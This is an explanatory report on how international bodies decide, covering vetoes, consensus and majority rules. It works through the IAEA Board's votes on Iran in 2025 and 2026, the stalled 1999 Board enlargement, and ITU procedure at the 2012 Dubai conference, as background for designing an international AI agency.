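# Vetoes, consensus and majority voting in international technology bodies, and what they imply for an AI agency

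## What a veto is, and the ways states can decide together

An international organisation is a body that states create by treaty to jointly handle matters such as radio frequencies, nuclear inspections or loans to governments. The treaty sets out how members make decisions, and above all how many must agree. A veto is the power of a single state to stop a decision that the others want. Some treaties give every member a veto, and some give one only to a few named states. Many give no state a veto, but a few states together can still block decisions. Governments and researchers have discussed creating an international organisation for artificial intelligence (AI), and the drafters of its charter would have to choose among these arrangements.

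### One vote under six rules

Suppose an organisation's twelve member states vote on a motion. Six vote yes, two vote no and four abstain. Whether the motion passes depends on the voting rule.

A simple majority requires more yes votes than no votes among the members "present and voting". Rule 86 of the UN General Assembly's *Rules of Procedure* limits that phrase to members who vote yes or no, so the four abstentions are not counted and the motion passes by 6 to 2. A qualified majority is any threshold above one half. The motion also passes if that threshold is two thirds of those present and voting, because six of eight votes is 75 per cent.

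Both results reverse if the yes votes are measured against all twelve members. A majority is then seven and two thirds is eight, and the motion has six. The legal scholar Adrian Vermeule, in *Absolute Voting Rules* (2005), calls rules of this type absolute. Under such rules, an abstention hurts a motion as much as a no vote. United Nations lawyers once had to advise whether a proposal to hold a General Assembly session in a member's capital needed yes votes from 75 states, then more than half of the membership.

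Unanimity requires a yes from every member, so any one of the two opponents or four abstainers is enough to defeat the motion. Under consensus, nobody votes. InforMEA, a United Nations information portal on environmental treaties, says the presiding officer usually judges the sense of the meeting, asks whether there is consensus, and declares the matter decided if no party formally objects. A formal objection is a spoken or written statement telling the meeting that a delegation objects to adoption. If either opponent makes one, the motion fails. If both only criticize the motion in speeches, it passes, and the four abstainers don't prevent it.

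| Rule | What the motion needs | Result with 6 yes, 2 no, 4 abstaining | Blocking minority if all twelve vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority, present and voting | More yes than no | Passes | 6 |
| Two thirds, present and voting | 6 of the 8 votes cast | Passes | 5 |
| Majority of all members | 7 yes votes | Fails by one | 6 |
| Two thirds of all members | 8 yes votes | Fails by two | 5 |
| Unanimity | 12 yes votes | Fails | 1 |
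| Consensus | No formal objection | Fails if either opponent objects | 1 (by objecting, without a vote) |

The last column gives the blocking minority, the smallest group whose opposition stops a decision. Under a present-and-voting rule, this minority shrinks when states abstain. With four abstainers, three no votes out of eight would have defeated the motion at the two-thirds threshold.

Something close to this happened with the Arms Trade Treaty in 2013. The rules of the final negotiating conference required consensus, as DIPublico's *What is the Meaning of “Consensus” in International Decision Making?* recounts. Syria, Iran and North Korea objected to the text, so on 28 March the conference failed to adopt it. A few days later the General Assembly put the treaty to a vote and adopted it by 154 to 3, with 23 abstentions. The three opponents, about 2 per cent of the 157 states that voted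 for or against, could block the treaty when consensus was required but not when it was put to a vote.

Other rules put the burden on the opponents. Under tacit acceptance, an adopted rule binds members after a deadline unless enough of them object. If the twelve states had set the required number of objections at four, the two opponents could not have stopped the rule. An opt-out lets a member declare that an adopted rule will not bind it, so the two opponents could exempt themselves while the other ten went ahead. Reverse consensus puts the heaviest burden on opponents, because a decision stands unless every member agrees to reject it. One supporter could therefore uphold a decision that the other eleven states opposed.

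### Formal and de facto vetoes

A formal veto is a named state's written right to stop a decision by voting no. The best-known vetoes belong to the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. If the charter of the twelve states gave one of the two opponents a veto, the motion would fail whatever the voting threshold.

A state has a de facto veto when it can block a decision without a written right to do so. Consensus practice can create one, as it did for the three states that objected to the Arms Trade Treaty. Weighted voting, in which members hold different numbers of votes according to money, use or size, can also create one. *Voting Rules in International Organizations*, by the law professors Posner and Sykes (2014), puts the American share of votes in the International Monetary Fund (IMF) at about 17 per cent. Amendments to the Fund's founding agreement need 85 per cent of the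 votes, so they cannot pass if the United States opposes them.

Financial contributions can also give states influence beyond their votes. *Reconciling Power and Equality* (2000), an article on voting methods, warns that large states which lose votes may reduce their participation or work behind the scenes to undo the result. One of its examples is the Kassebaum Amendment of 1985, with which the US Congress threatened to cut the American contribution to the United Nations unless budget votes reflected what each member paid. Zamora's *Voting in International Economic Organizations* (1980) quotes a 1954 article by McIntyre that uses the phrase "invisible weighting" for this kind of influence. McIntyre argued that the states with the largest interest in a subject have influence beyond their votes under any voting system. If that influence fails to produce broad agreement, passing a disputed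 measure by weighted vote achieves little in an agency that depends on governments to carry out its decisions.

Some of these de facto vetoes are firmer than others. A state with 17 per cent of the votes can block any decision that needs 85 per cent, as reliably as if it had a written right of veto. A threat to withhold money is less reliable, because the majority can go ahead anyway, and the threatening state may then decide that carrying out the threat would do it too much harm.

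### Who decides, and what the decision binds

Most organisations have a conference in which all members sit, a smaller board that meets more often, and a secretariat, the permanent staff who prepare decisions and carry them out. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, has a General Conference of all its members and a Board of 35. A state without a seat on the board has no vote there, so how seats are filled matters almost as much as the voting threshold. Some charters therefore provide designated seats, which states receive for their technical standing rather than by general election. Secretariats do not vote, but Zamora found that in agencies with practical tasks, senior officials and the representatives of the most influential members often settle matters outside the formal procedure.

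Calling a whole organisation a "majority body" can mislead. According to Posner and Sykes, the World Trade Organization (WTO) normally works by consensus but has voting thresholds of two thirds for admitting members and three quarters for waiving obligations.

Decisions also differ in their legal force. A binding decision legally obliges members to comply, including those that voted no, while a recommendation leaves them free to choose. General Assembly resolutions are mostly recommendations. Posner and Sykes attribute this to the voting rule, arguing that the powerful states expected the majority to outvote them and so made sure that resolutions would not be binding. The same states insisted on a veto in the Security Council, which can bind every UN member. Zamora saw a related pattern among economic organisations, where bodies that can only make recommendations tend to have simple voting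 procedures and the required majority rises with the importance of the body's purpose. A precedent for majority voting is therefore weak evidence that states would accept it for binding decisions, unless the precedent also involved binding decisions.

### Where one state can stop a decision

A single state may be able to block a decision well before a vote or long after it. The earliest opportunity is when a new member joins. Two thirds of the WTO's members can admit a newcomer, but each existing member can veto the extension of its own trade obligations to that newcomer. The next opportunity is when a meeting sets its agenda. If the agenda is adopted by consensus, one objection keeps a subject off it, and nobody learns how a vote would have gone.

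The next stage is adoption, which the twelve-state example covers. For a treaty, adoption only settles the text. The treaty usually enters into force, or starts to bind, only after governments ratify it, that is, give their formal consent at home. The original rules for amending the constitution of the International Labour Organization (ILO) combined a majority vote at adoption with a veto at ratification. The peace treaty of 1919, quoted in *Unanimous Consent in International Organization* (1928), let two thirds of the votes cast adopt an amendment. But the amendment took effect only once it had been ratified by three fourths of the members and by every state represented on the Council of the League of Nations, so a Council state that lost the vote could still block the amendment by not ratifying it.

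At the final stage, enforcement, an inspection agency that has found a violation by majority vote may have to ask the Security Council for any compulsory measure, which a permanent member can veto.

### What a higher threshold costs

Posner and Sykes use two kinds of cost to explain why states keep asking for vetoes despite the trouble they cause. Decision costs are the effort of reaching agreement and the lost value of agreements that are never reached. Exploitation costs are the harm to states that lose a vote. A higher voting threshold raises decision costs, because more states must agree, and lowers exploitation costs, because fewer states can be outvoted.

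The twelve-state vote shows how both arise. Suppose each of the six supporters gains 10 from the motion, each of the two opponents loses 5, and the abstainers are unaffected. The group gains 50 overall, but a unanimity rule blocks the motion unless the supporters pay each opponent at least 5. Posner and Sykes note that such payments between states can be expensive to arrange. Worse, any state can hold out for a payment even if the motion doesn't hurt it, so an abstainer could demand a share of the 50 in return for voting yes.

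If each supporter instead gains 1 and each opponent loses 10, the group loses 14, but the motion still passes by 6 to 2. Every threshold treats the two cases the same, because a vote records which side a state is on, not how much it cares. Posner and Sykes suggest quadratic voting as a theoretical remedy. Members could buy extra votes on the issues that matter most to them, at a price that rises with the square of the number bought. They concede that the idea may be too unusual for states to adopt soon.

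The underlying argument comes from *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), where the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock developed it for citizens choosing a constitution. Their chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions* considers a group of *N* people, of whom *k* must agree before the group acts. Each person expects external costs *C*(*k*), the damage from decisions that others make, and decision-making costs *D*(*k*). At *k* = 1, anyone can commit the group. Buchanan and Tullock imagine a town where any resident can order street repairs at common expense, which leads to far too many repairs. *C* falls as *k* rises and reaches zero at *k* = *N*, where each person can veto any decision.

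*D* rises with *k*, and rises steeply near unanimity. When a proposal needs the consent of only some members, its backers can replace anyone who asks too much. When it needs everyone's consent, no member can be replaced, so each can gain by holding out. Buchanan and Tullock thought bargaining costs in a large group might then approach infinity. The best rule is the *k* that minimizes *C*(*k*) + *D*(*k*). If only decision costs mattered, the best rule would be dictatorship, as they observe in another chapter of the book, *The Costs of Decision-Making*.

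On this reasoning, the best threshold depends on the subject, and neither one half nor two thirds has any special merit. Where a group decision could take away rights that people already hold, *C* stays high until *k* is nearly *N*, and a cautious person may prefer no collective action to action without a near-veto. Applied to states, the argument implies that one organisation will need different thresholds for different subjects, and that a government which fears a severe loss on some subject will demand a veto over it or stay out.

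This reasoning applies less well to states than to citizens, because a citizen outvoted on a tax still has to pay it, while an outvoted state may not comply. In *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations*, the economists Giovanni Maggi and Massimo Morelli model an organisation without any outside enforcer, in which members follow a decision only if doing so serves them. They find that unanimity is the best system under a wide range of conditions. A low voting threshold saves the time and effort of bargaining only if the outvoted states comply.

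### From unanimity to a mixture of rules

According to Zamora, early diplomatic conferences assumed that every state had an equal voice and that no state could be bound without its consent. The second assumption led to a rule of unanimity. In the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, technical unions began to decide by majority instead. Unanimity was impractical for their work, their powers were narrow enough for governments to give up the veto, and the experts whom governments sent accepted defeat more readily than diplomats did. The Central Commission for the Navigation of the Rhine, established in 1804, used weighted votes to choose its chief inspector. When governments drafted the Covenant of the League of Nations after the First World War, the British delegate Lord Robert Cecil still declared that "all international decisions must by the nature of things be unanimous". The League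 kept unanimity for important questions but in practice drifted towards procedures that allowed majority decisions.

Organisations planned from 1944 onwards used a mixture of voting rules. The IMF and the World Bank tied votes to economic strength. The permanent members of the Security Council got a veto, while most of the rest of the United Nations used majority voting with one vote per state, often with a higher threshold for sensitive matters. In the 1960s and 1970s, developing countries pressed for a larger say in the bodies with weighted voting. Blake and Payton (2015), in *Balancing Design Objectives*, recorded the original voting rules of 266 organisations founded between 1944 and 2005. Around 45 per cent used majority voting, 35 per cent unanimity and 20 per cent weighted voting. The unanimity figure includes consensus bodies, so it overstates how many organisations required every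 member to vote yes.

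## Majority voting on the IAEA Board of Governors

No member of the IAEA has a veto. The agency's 35-state Board makes most of its important decisions by majority vote, including whether a country has broken its safeguards agreement, under which inspectors check that nuclear material does not go into weapons. Between June 2025 and September 2026, the Board adopted four resolutions on Iran even though Russia and China, which have both sat on the Board for decades, voted against them.

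### Who sits on the Board

The Board has 13 designated seats and 22 elected ones. Under the Statute, the IAEA's founding treaty, the outgoing Board designates the ten members "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy", a criterion that includes producing raw materials such as uranium. The Statute also divides the world into eight areas, and the Board adds the most advanced member from each area not represented among the ten. In practice this adds three states.

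The General Conference elects the other 22 Board members. Five come from Latin America, four each from Western Europe and Africa, three from Eastern Europe, two from the Middle East and South Asia, and one each from the Far East and from South East Asia and the Pacific. The last two seats shift among areas in Africa, Asia and the Pacific.

An elected state serves two years and cannot run again for the next term. A designated state serves only one year, but the Board can designate it again without limit. Since the designated states belong to the outgoing Board, they vote on which states get the designated seats next.

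### What needs a simple majority and what needs two thirds

The Board holds most of the power. The Conference elects Board members, admits new states, and approves the budget and the choice of Director General, who heads the secretariat. On most other subjects, the Conference can only discuss and recommend.

The Board alone decides whether a state is in breach. If inspectors report a breach and the Board agrees, under Article XII of the Statute the Board must call on the state to remedy it and must report it to all members, the Security Council and the UN General Assembly. The General Conference approves most of the agency's reports to the United Nations, but the Statute exempts reports of a breach, so the wider membership cannot block them.

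Both bodies give each member one vote and count only yes and no votes.

| Decision | Who takes it | Majority of those present and voting |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a breach and reporting it | Board | Simple |
| Admitting a new member | Board recommends, Conference approves | Simple |
| Amount of the budget | Board, then Conference | Two thirds in each |
| Appointing the Director General | Board, with the Conference's approval | Two thirds on the Board |
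| Suspending a persistent violator | Conference, on the Board's recommendation | Two thirds in the Conference |
| Amending the Statute | Conference | Two thirds, then acceptance by two thirds of all members |

The IAEA's *Rules and Procedures of the Board of Governors* set the two-thirds rule for the Director General and also require a two-thirds majority to change the rules or to reopen a question within four months. A tie defeats a motion. The Board can add subjects to the two-thirds list by simple majority, so 18 states could make breach findings harder to adopt.

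A single state has few procedural ways to block the Board. Any IAEA member can put an item on the provisional agenda, any Board member can call a meeting, and motions to adjourn a debate go to an immediate vote. A group of at least 12 Board members could block a meeting by staying away, because the Board needs 24 members present for a quorum.

### Why states accepted designated seats

The designated seats date from negotiations in 1955 and 1956, which Mayhew (2026) reconstructs from the agency's archives in *A Long and Tiresome Journey*. The United States first circulated a draft with a board of 16. Five seats would go to the most important contributors of nuclear material and technical assistance, five to other principal producers and contributors, and only six to states that the Conference elected.

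The planned agency would receive nuclear material from its members and pass it on for peaceful projects, so it depended on the few states that could supply any. Belgium, then one of the main producers, argued that there would be no agency without the producers and that they should be guaranteed seats. Most of the twelve governments that negotiated the statute in Washington accepted designated seats for the most important contributors.

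The second group of five met more resistance. Burma feared a "monopoly" by some countries, and Denmark feared "a new division of nations into groups of unequal status". Egypt wanted states that claimed superiority in atomic energy to prove it. India warned of a new "colonial situation" if a few industrial countries dominated the Board, although India later received a designated seat. Israel complained that no major international organisation used such a tortuous method to choose its governing body.

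The twelve settled on 23 seats, 13 of them designated. At the New York conference that adopted the Statute, the Philippines proposed making three of the designated seats elected. Mayhew recounts that it did not press for a vote because it wanted to show it was willing to cooperate in founding the agency. The Statute then needed 18 ratifications, including at least three from among Canada, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. Blocking the agency would therefore have required at least three of those five states to withhold ratification.

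The nuclear suppliers were assured a place on the Board, though they could still lose a vote there, while states that depended on election were not guaranteed a place. According to South Africa, the negotiators had informally agreed that Africa and the Middle East would get one of the three elected seats not tied to any area. At the first election, in 1957, the Conference did not elect the area's second candidate. In 1961 it called by acclamation for more seats for the area, but passed over an African candidate at the same session. The Board then invited Ghana and Tunisia to attend without a vote, which some members called "second-class membership".

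In 1961 the Soviet Union objected to an "automatic voting majority" of Western powers and their allies, and wanted socialist, capitalist and neutral countries to hold a third of the seats each. Even that share would not have let the socialist states block a decision by themselves, because a decision that needs a two-thirds majority, such as one on the budget, still passes if exactly a third of the Board votes no and everyone else votes yes. They would have needed at least one other member to vote no or abstain.

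### Lasting presence without a veto

By 1969 the United States was describing the designated states as "11 de facto permanent members". The lists of designated states for 1957, 1963 and 1973 support that description. Australia, Canada, France, India, Japan, South Africa, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States are on all three, while Latin America's seat passed from Brazil to Argentina and back.

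Mayhew found that the Board had failed for seven years to agree on more elected seats, but recommended an extra designated seat "unanimously and even without any discussion" when China joined in 1984. China has held a designated seat ever since. Since 2015, Iran has complained that the Board's "self-perpetuating, quasi-permanent membership" leaves the General Conference subordinate to a body on which most IAEA members can never sit.

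States qualify for these seats through technical standing rather than possession of nuclear weapons, which is why Japan and Canada could qualify alongside the United States. Pakistan proposed in 1969 that only the nuclear-weapon states should have permanent seats, but the proposal got little support.

The designated states' share of the Board has also shrunk. In 1957 they held 13 of 23 seats, enough to win any simple-majority vote if they voted together. They now hold 13 of 35, five short of a majority but still enough to block a two-thirds decision. Belgium argued in 1985 that no plan for a new Board had a chance unless it preserved this "blocking third". On Iran, however, the designated states have split, with the United States, Britain and France on one side and Russia and China on the other.

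### The four votes on Iran

The dispute began with traces of uranium that inspectors found at places Iran had not declared. On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards obligations. UN Geneva's *Atomic watchdog says Iran not complying with nuclear safeguards* gives the result as 19 votes for, three against and 11 abstentions. The news agency AP reported that Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against.

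Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States soon joined in. Iran then refused inspectors access to the damaged sites. On 20 November 2025, the Board voted 19 to 3, with 12 abstentions, for a resolution demanding cooperation and information about enriched uranium. *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* (Davenport, 2025) lists China, Niger and Russia as the opponents. Newsday reported that the same three countries voted no in June 2026, when the Board passed a further demand for information and access by 21 to 3, with 10 abstentions.

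On 9 September 2026 the Board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council (Murphy, 2026, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*). Russia, China and Niger again voted against.

| Vote | Yes | No | Abstained | Yes votes needed | If every abstainer had voted no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June 2025 | 19 | 3 | 11 | 12 of 22 | Passes, 19 to 14 |
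| 20 November 2025 | 19 | 3 | 12 | 12 of 22 | Passes, 19 to 15 |
| June 2026 | 21 | 3 | 10 | 13 of 24 | Passes, 21 to 13 |
| 9 September 2026 | 23 | 3 | 8 | 14 of 26 | Passes, 23 to 11 |

The June 2025 resolution received 19 yes votes and three no votes, so 22 members counted as "present and voting". It needed 12 votes and passed with seven to spare. Russia, China and Burkina Faso needed 19 no votes to force a tie, but they would have had only 16 if the 11 members that abstained and the two that took no part had all joined them. The September 2026 resolution needed 14 of 26 votes and got 23. The three opponents and the nine members that abstained or did not vote totalled 12. Once 18 members of the 35-member Board vote yes, the other 17 cannot defeat a motion that needs a simple majority.

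In each of the 2026 ballots, one member could not vote because of unpaid contributions. The Statute suspends the vote of a member whose arrears reach two years' contributions, and ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026) says one member could not vote in September for that reason. The member excluded in June was Venezuela, according to Iran Daily's *Iran vows to protect own rights against ‘flawed’ IAEA resolution*. Venezuela had cast the only vote against an Iran resolution in 2005, but one more vote against would not have changed either result in 2026.

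A higher threshold would have given the abstainers more power. The June 2025 resolution received 19 yes votes, or 86 per cent of the votes cast, so it would also have passed under a two-thirds rule. But if the 11 abstainers had voted no under that rule, the resolution would have needed 22 of 33 votes and fallen three short. If the rule had required two thirds of all 35 members, or 24 votes, none of the four resolutions would have passed. The actual rule let governments withhold support without stopping a resolution, and between eight and 12 did so each time.

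### The habit of consensus, and the argument over voting

Despite these rules, Board members usually try to avoid a vote. When the Board first found Iran in non-compliance, in September 2005, it voted 22 to 1 with 12 abstentions. The Arms Control Association noted at the time that the Board usually adopted such resolutions by consensus and voted only as a last resort. In remarks published by the IAEA, Mohamed ElBaradei, then Director General, regretted that the Board had not reached consensus, "as is customary here", and said that the membership needed to be united.

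A Board member that objects can therefore deny a resolution the authority of unanimous support and force a vote that shows how many members back it. But it cannot block the resolution the way the three objectors blocked the Arms Trade Treaty at its consensus conference.

Iran treats the absence of consensus as a defect. Murphy reported that after the September 2026 vote, Iran's mission to the agency complained that the Board had "nonconsensually adopted" another political resolution. In June the mission had spoken of a "shaky vote". IntelliNews quoted Iran's spokesperson Baghaei, who pointed out that about a third of the Board had opposed the September resolution or withheld support. Eleven of the 35 members did so, but only three voted no, and the other eight abstained.

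China and Russia joined Iran in a statement that the referral had no legal basis and risked politicizing a technical matter, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). The analyst Tariq Rauf made a similar complaint about the Board in *Is the IAEA Board up to the job* (2024), describing "rampant politicization, factionalism and lack of technical focus" and divisions over Syria, North Korea and naval nuclear propulsion as well as Iran.

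The resolution's sponsors, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States, argued in a joint statement, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), that safeguards are not optional and that the Statute obliges the Board to report a breach once it has found one. They said the Board had repeatedly delayed its report to give Iran time, and Iran had responded by cooperating less. Their argument implies that no single government should be able to block a finding of breach, as Russia, China or Niger could have done under a consensus requirement.

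The sponsors have the stronger case on voting procedure, because the Statute requires a majority and consensus in Vienna is only a custom. Iran's charge that politics shaped the decision is harder to dismiss. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case* describes the reporting of breaches as automatic in theory, yet the Board waited almost 15 months between its finding and its report. The sponsors themselves said the delay was meant to give Iran a chance to change course, which is a diplomatic judgement.

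Iran also blames the American and Israeli attacks for its failure to admit inspectors. That explanation applies to the dispute over the bombed sites but not to the finding of 12 June 2025, which came before the bombing and concerned the older uranium traces.

The majority vote for the November 2025 resolution did not get inspectors into the damaged sites. Afterward, Iran formally ended an agreement with the agency on resuming inspections there. The resolution may have done little practical harm, because Davenport notes that Iran had already called the agreement void and had taken no steps to carry it out. Still, the Board's majority could only make demands and report Iran to the Security Council, where Russia and China have the vetoes they lack on the Board.

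In February 2006, by contrast, both countries voted with the majority when the Board first reported Iran to the Security Council. Iran Watch's *IAEA: Board of Governors Vote Tally* (2006) records 27 votes for, three against and five abstentions. The 2006 and 2026 resolutions passed under the same rule, but two permanent members of the Security Council already opposed the 2026 resolution when it arrived there.

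### The deadlock of 2009

In 2009, the Board's two-thirds rule allowed a minority to block the leading candidate to replace ElBaradei. Most Western states backed Yukiya Amano of Japan, while Abdul Samad Minty of South Africa drew support mainly from developing countries. Amano led in the March ballots but did not reach two thirds, and the Board reopened the contest to new candidates.

On 2 July the Board chose Amano by 23 votes to 11, with one abstention. He needed two thirds of the votes cast, which meant 23 of 34. If the abstaining state had voted no, he would have needed 24 of 35 and fallen one short, so one government's choice to abstain decided the outcome even though no single state had a veto. Any 12 states could have blocked a candidate whom the other 23 wanted. A simple majority rule would have settled the matter in March.

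### Why the 1999 enlargement is still not in force

Changing the Board's size requires amending the Statute. The Conference must approve the amendment by two thirds of the votes cast, and two thirds of all members must then accept it through their own constitutional procedures. The amendment then binds every member, including those that opposed it, but a state unwilling to accept it can leave the agency.

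The first two enlargements passed both stages quickly. The Conference approved two extra seats in October 1961, and the change took effect in February 1963. In 1970 the Conference voted 54 to 9, with 13 abstentions, for a Board of 34, although the Soviet Union had backed a smaller one. That change took effect in June 1973.

Pressure for a third enlargement began in 1977. Pakistan pointed out that countries in Africa and in the Middle East and South Asia waited more than nine years on average for a seat on the Board, compared with less than six elsewhere. The United States replied that technical advancement and financial contributions should count alongside geography. In a later paper, it warned that a Board of 44 would make consensus harder to reach and might turn from an executive body into a legislative one. Spain proposed a formula to enlarge the Board automatically as membership grew.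 After 22 years of talks, the Conference approved an increase to 43 seats on 1 October 1999.

The amendment has lacked enough acceptances ever since. Mayhew counts 60 by 2017 and 68 by 2025. The number required rose from 96 in 2007 to 120 in 2025, because it increases by two for every three states that join the agency. At the recent rate of one acceptance a year, the missing 52 would take until about 2077, even if no other state joined. A government that does not act on the amendment delays it as much as one that refuses it.

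The larger Board would have 18 designated seats and 25 elected ones. The designated share would rise from 37 to 42 per cent, so the states that have pressed for more elected seats would gain seats but hold a smaller share of the Board. The proportion of members on the existing Board has shrunk, from 23 of 60 in 1957 to 35 of about 180 today.

Even with 120 acceptances, the amendment could not take effect until the Board and the Conference had each approved, by 90 per cent of those present and voting, a list assigning every IAEA member to one of the eight areas. If all 35 Board members voted, four no votes would defeat the list. Any later change to the list would require consensus within each area it affects, so a single state in any of those areas could block it.

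These conditions grew out of a dispute over Israel. In 1998 Kuwait, writing for the Arab members, rejected any solution that placed Israel in the Middle East and South Asia area before a comprehensive peace. It also wanted each area to have a say over who could join. Mayhew reads the stricter rules on the list, which Slovenia proposed in 1999, as the safeguards the Arab states had sought.

No official list exists yet. When Mayhew asked governments whether anyone had drafted one, some said that having one would be too politically sensitive, and others said there were several.

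Without an agreed list, the existing members of an area group decide whom to admit. Some IAEA members, which diplomats call "arealess states", belong to no group and can't stand for an elected seat, although the Statute declares all members equal. Kazakhstan circulated a list of 17 such states in 2023. The Conference then voted 99 to 2, with 16 abstentions, to encourage the groups to be flexible, but it could not make them admit anyone.

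Kazakhstan had been trying to join a regional group for about 30 years. In 2025 it announced that it would run against the Philippines for the Far East seat, which raised fears of an open dispute at that year's Conference. Delegations agreed on the Conference floor that the Far East group would admit Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan unless someone objected before the Board met in November. Kazakhstan then joined the group.

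A group of states that supports the members without an area has also circulated a paper proposing specific areas for them, including Western Europe for Israel, but the paper has little support. Most states without an area want to bring the 1999 amendment into force, while Iran wants to rethink the Board's whole structure. In September 2026, twelve members still had no area, and most of them had not accepted the amendment themselves.

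## Consensus first, then a vote: the ITU and the chemical weapons organisation

The IAEA Board looks for consensus and votes when it cannot find any. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency that coordinates radio frequencies and sets technical standards for networks, has similar rules, but its members rarely vote except in elections. They did vote in 2012 while revising a treaty, and 55 of the 144 delegations entitled to sign the revised treaty did not sign it. The treaty that governs the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) requires members to try for consensus and, if they fail, to wait a day and then vote. They have outvoted Russia this way over Syria.

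### What the ITU's rules allow

Article 3 of the ITU Constitution gives each of the 194 member states one vote, regardless of how much it pays or how many networks it runs. Members vote at the Plenipotentiary Conference, the ITU's highest body, which meets every four years. They also vote at world conferences that revise treaties and in the Council, a smaller body that governs between Plenipotentiary Conferences. States far behind on their contributions lose their vote. In a guide to its 2012 conference, the ITU said that 17 of its 193 members at the time could not vote. Companies and civil society groups attend the Plenipotentiary Conference only as observers, according to *Background Paper on ITU Plenipotentiary 2026* (2026) by the Internet Society, a non-profit that wrote the paper to rally support for an Internet that governments do not run alone.

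Under the ITU's *General Rules of Conferences, Assemblies and Meetings of the Union*, delegates can discuss a proposal only if at least one delegation besides its proposer supports it. After the discussion the meeting decides, "if necessary by a vote". The chair calls votes, but any delegation can press for one by moving to close the debate. At most one speaker may support that motion and two oppose it before the meeting votes on it. If the motion passes, the chair must immediately call a vote on the proposal itself. Opponents can first move to postpone the debate, but they need a majority for that too. A majority can therefore force a vote within minutes, and no single delegation can prevent it.

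Delegates normally vote by show of hands. Two delegations can ask for a roll call and five can ask for a secret ballot, if they do so before voting begins. The ITU noted in its guide that no conference had ever held a roll call.

An ordinary proposal needs a simple majority of those present and voting. A plenary meeting also needs a quorum of more than half of the accredited delegations that have a vote. A committee cannot vote twice on the same proposal. A plenary can vote again only if a majority of all members entitled to vote ask for it at least a full day after the original vote (or sooner on the last day of a conference).

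The ITU also has an unusual rule for mass abstention. If more than half of the delegations casting a vote abstain, the meeting must postpone the matter, and abstentions no longer count at the later meeting. Suppose 30 delegations vote yes, 18 vote no and 52 abstain. The proposal has more yes votes than no votes, but it is postponed because more than half of the 100 delegations abstained. If everyone votes the same way at the later meeting, it passes by 30 to 18. Abstainers can therefore delay a proposal once, but they have to vote no to defeat it. A delegation that declares it is not taking part does not count as abstaining, so it can't help to trigger the delay.

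Amending the ITU's founding treaties is harder. The Constitution sets out the basic structure and the Convention sets out the working details. ITU's *Collection of the basic texts of the International Telecommunication Union* (2011) contains both. Their amendment articles set thresholds as a share of all accredited delegations that have a vote. The table shows the effect for a conference of 144 such delegations, the number in Dubai in 2012.

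| Decision | Yes votes needed if all 144 vote | Yes votes needed if 44 abstain | Smallest group that can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary proposal | 73 | 51 | 72 if all vote, 50 if 44 abstain |
| Amending the Convention | 73 | 73 | 72, by voting no or abstaining |
| Amending the Constitution | 96 | 96 | 49, by voting no or abstaining |

Even an amendment that clears these thresholds takes effect only among the states that ratify it, unlike an amendment to the IAEA Statute.

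### How delegates avoid voting

The ITU's guide describes consensus as "the tradition and practice" for almost all decisions. Delegates put square brackets around disputed wording and carry on with the rest of the text, so an objector can hold up one phrase without rejecting the whole draft. They remove the brackets once they agree. The draft then goes to the plenary twice, first as a "blue" document and later as a "pink" one, and any delegation can object at either reading.

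If talks stall, the chair may "sound out the room" by asking delegations where they stand without calling a vote. The Council did something similar in August 2026, when it had to decide whether a conference planned for Doha could safely go ahead there or should move to Geneva at an extra cost of 1.51 million Swiss francs. About 30 Council members, a majority, spoke in favour of Doha. The Council kept Doha as the venue and authorised the Secretary-General to cancel if the city became unsafe. A ballot would have added little, since everyone in the room could count the speakers, and RCC's *ITU Council Holds Extraordinary Session* (2026) mentions no vote. (The RCC, a regional association of communications authorities mostly from former Soviet states, had itself argued for Doha.)

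Elections are the standing exception to consensus, because only one candidate can hold each post. The ITU fills its top posts and Council seats by secret ballot.

Delegates have a practical reason to avoid outvoting each other on treaties, because a majority can adopt wording over a government's objection but cannot make that government apply it. According to the ITU's guide, no country has to apply a treaty article that it has not ratified, and a state can enter a reservation, a formal statement that exempts it from part of the text. Maggi and Morelli's argument for unanimity therefore applies here.

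### Dubai, December 2012

The World Conference on International Telecommunications met in Dubai to revise the International Telecommunication Regulations, a 1988 treaty on how networks exchange traffic across borders. Ermert (2012), in *WCIT Split After Split “Vote” On Internet Governance Resolution*, reported that ITU Secretary-General Hamadoun Touré had said the organisation would keep to its rule of deciding by consensus, not by majority.

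The delegations disagreed over whether the conference should deal with the Internet. The American ambassador, Terry Kramer, said the United States had not come to discuss it. According to Ermert, the American and European governments saw even the slightest implication for the Internet as a reason not to sign. With a day left, the conference had still not agreed on which companies the treaty would cover, or whether it should mention network security and "unsolicited bulk electronic communication", which includes spam.

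At about 1.30 a.m. on 13 December, the delegates were discussing a non-binding resolution, separate from the treaty, on the ITU's role in Internet governance. After the United States and European countries spoke against it, the chair, Mohamed Al Ghanim, asked for a "sense of the room" and delegates held up their name plates. He then declared that a majority had adopted the resolution. New Zealand, Sweden and Spain entered reservations about the procedure. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, an American trade group, called it an "unexpected vote".

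Under the General Rules it was not a proper vote, because the chair must first formally announce the voting procedure and the question, and then declare that voting has begun. Those steps give delegations a chance to ask for a secret ballot or a roll call. Delegates who thought they were only showing their preferences had no reason to ask for either. Al Ghanim was entitled to sound out the room, but he then treated the result as a decision.

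That evening the conference held a formal vote on a sentence that African states wanted in the preamble, recognising a right of member states to access international telecommunication services. This right mattered to countries under sanctions. Opponents objected to giving it to governments in a passage about human rights. Iran asked for the vote, and the conference adopted the sentence by 77 to 33, with eight abstentions. The United States then announced that it would not sign the treaty.

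On 14 December, 89 of the 144 eligible delegations signed. Ermert lists the United States, the European Union's members and Japan among the 55 that did not, along with Kenya, Costa Rica and Colombia. The revised regulations took effect in 2015 for the states that had accepted them. The others could stay with the 1988 text, which also continues to govern their dealings with states that accepted the new one.

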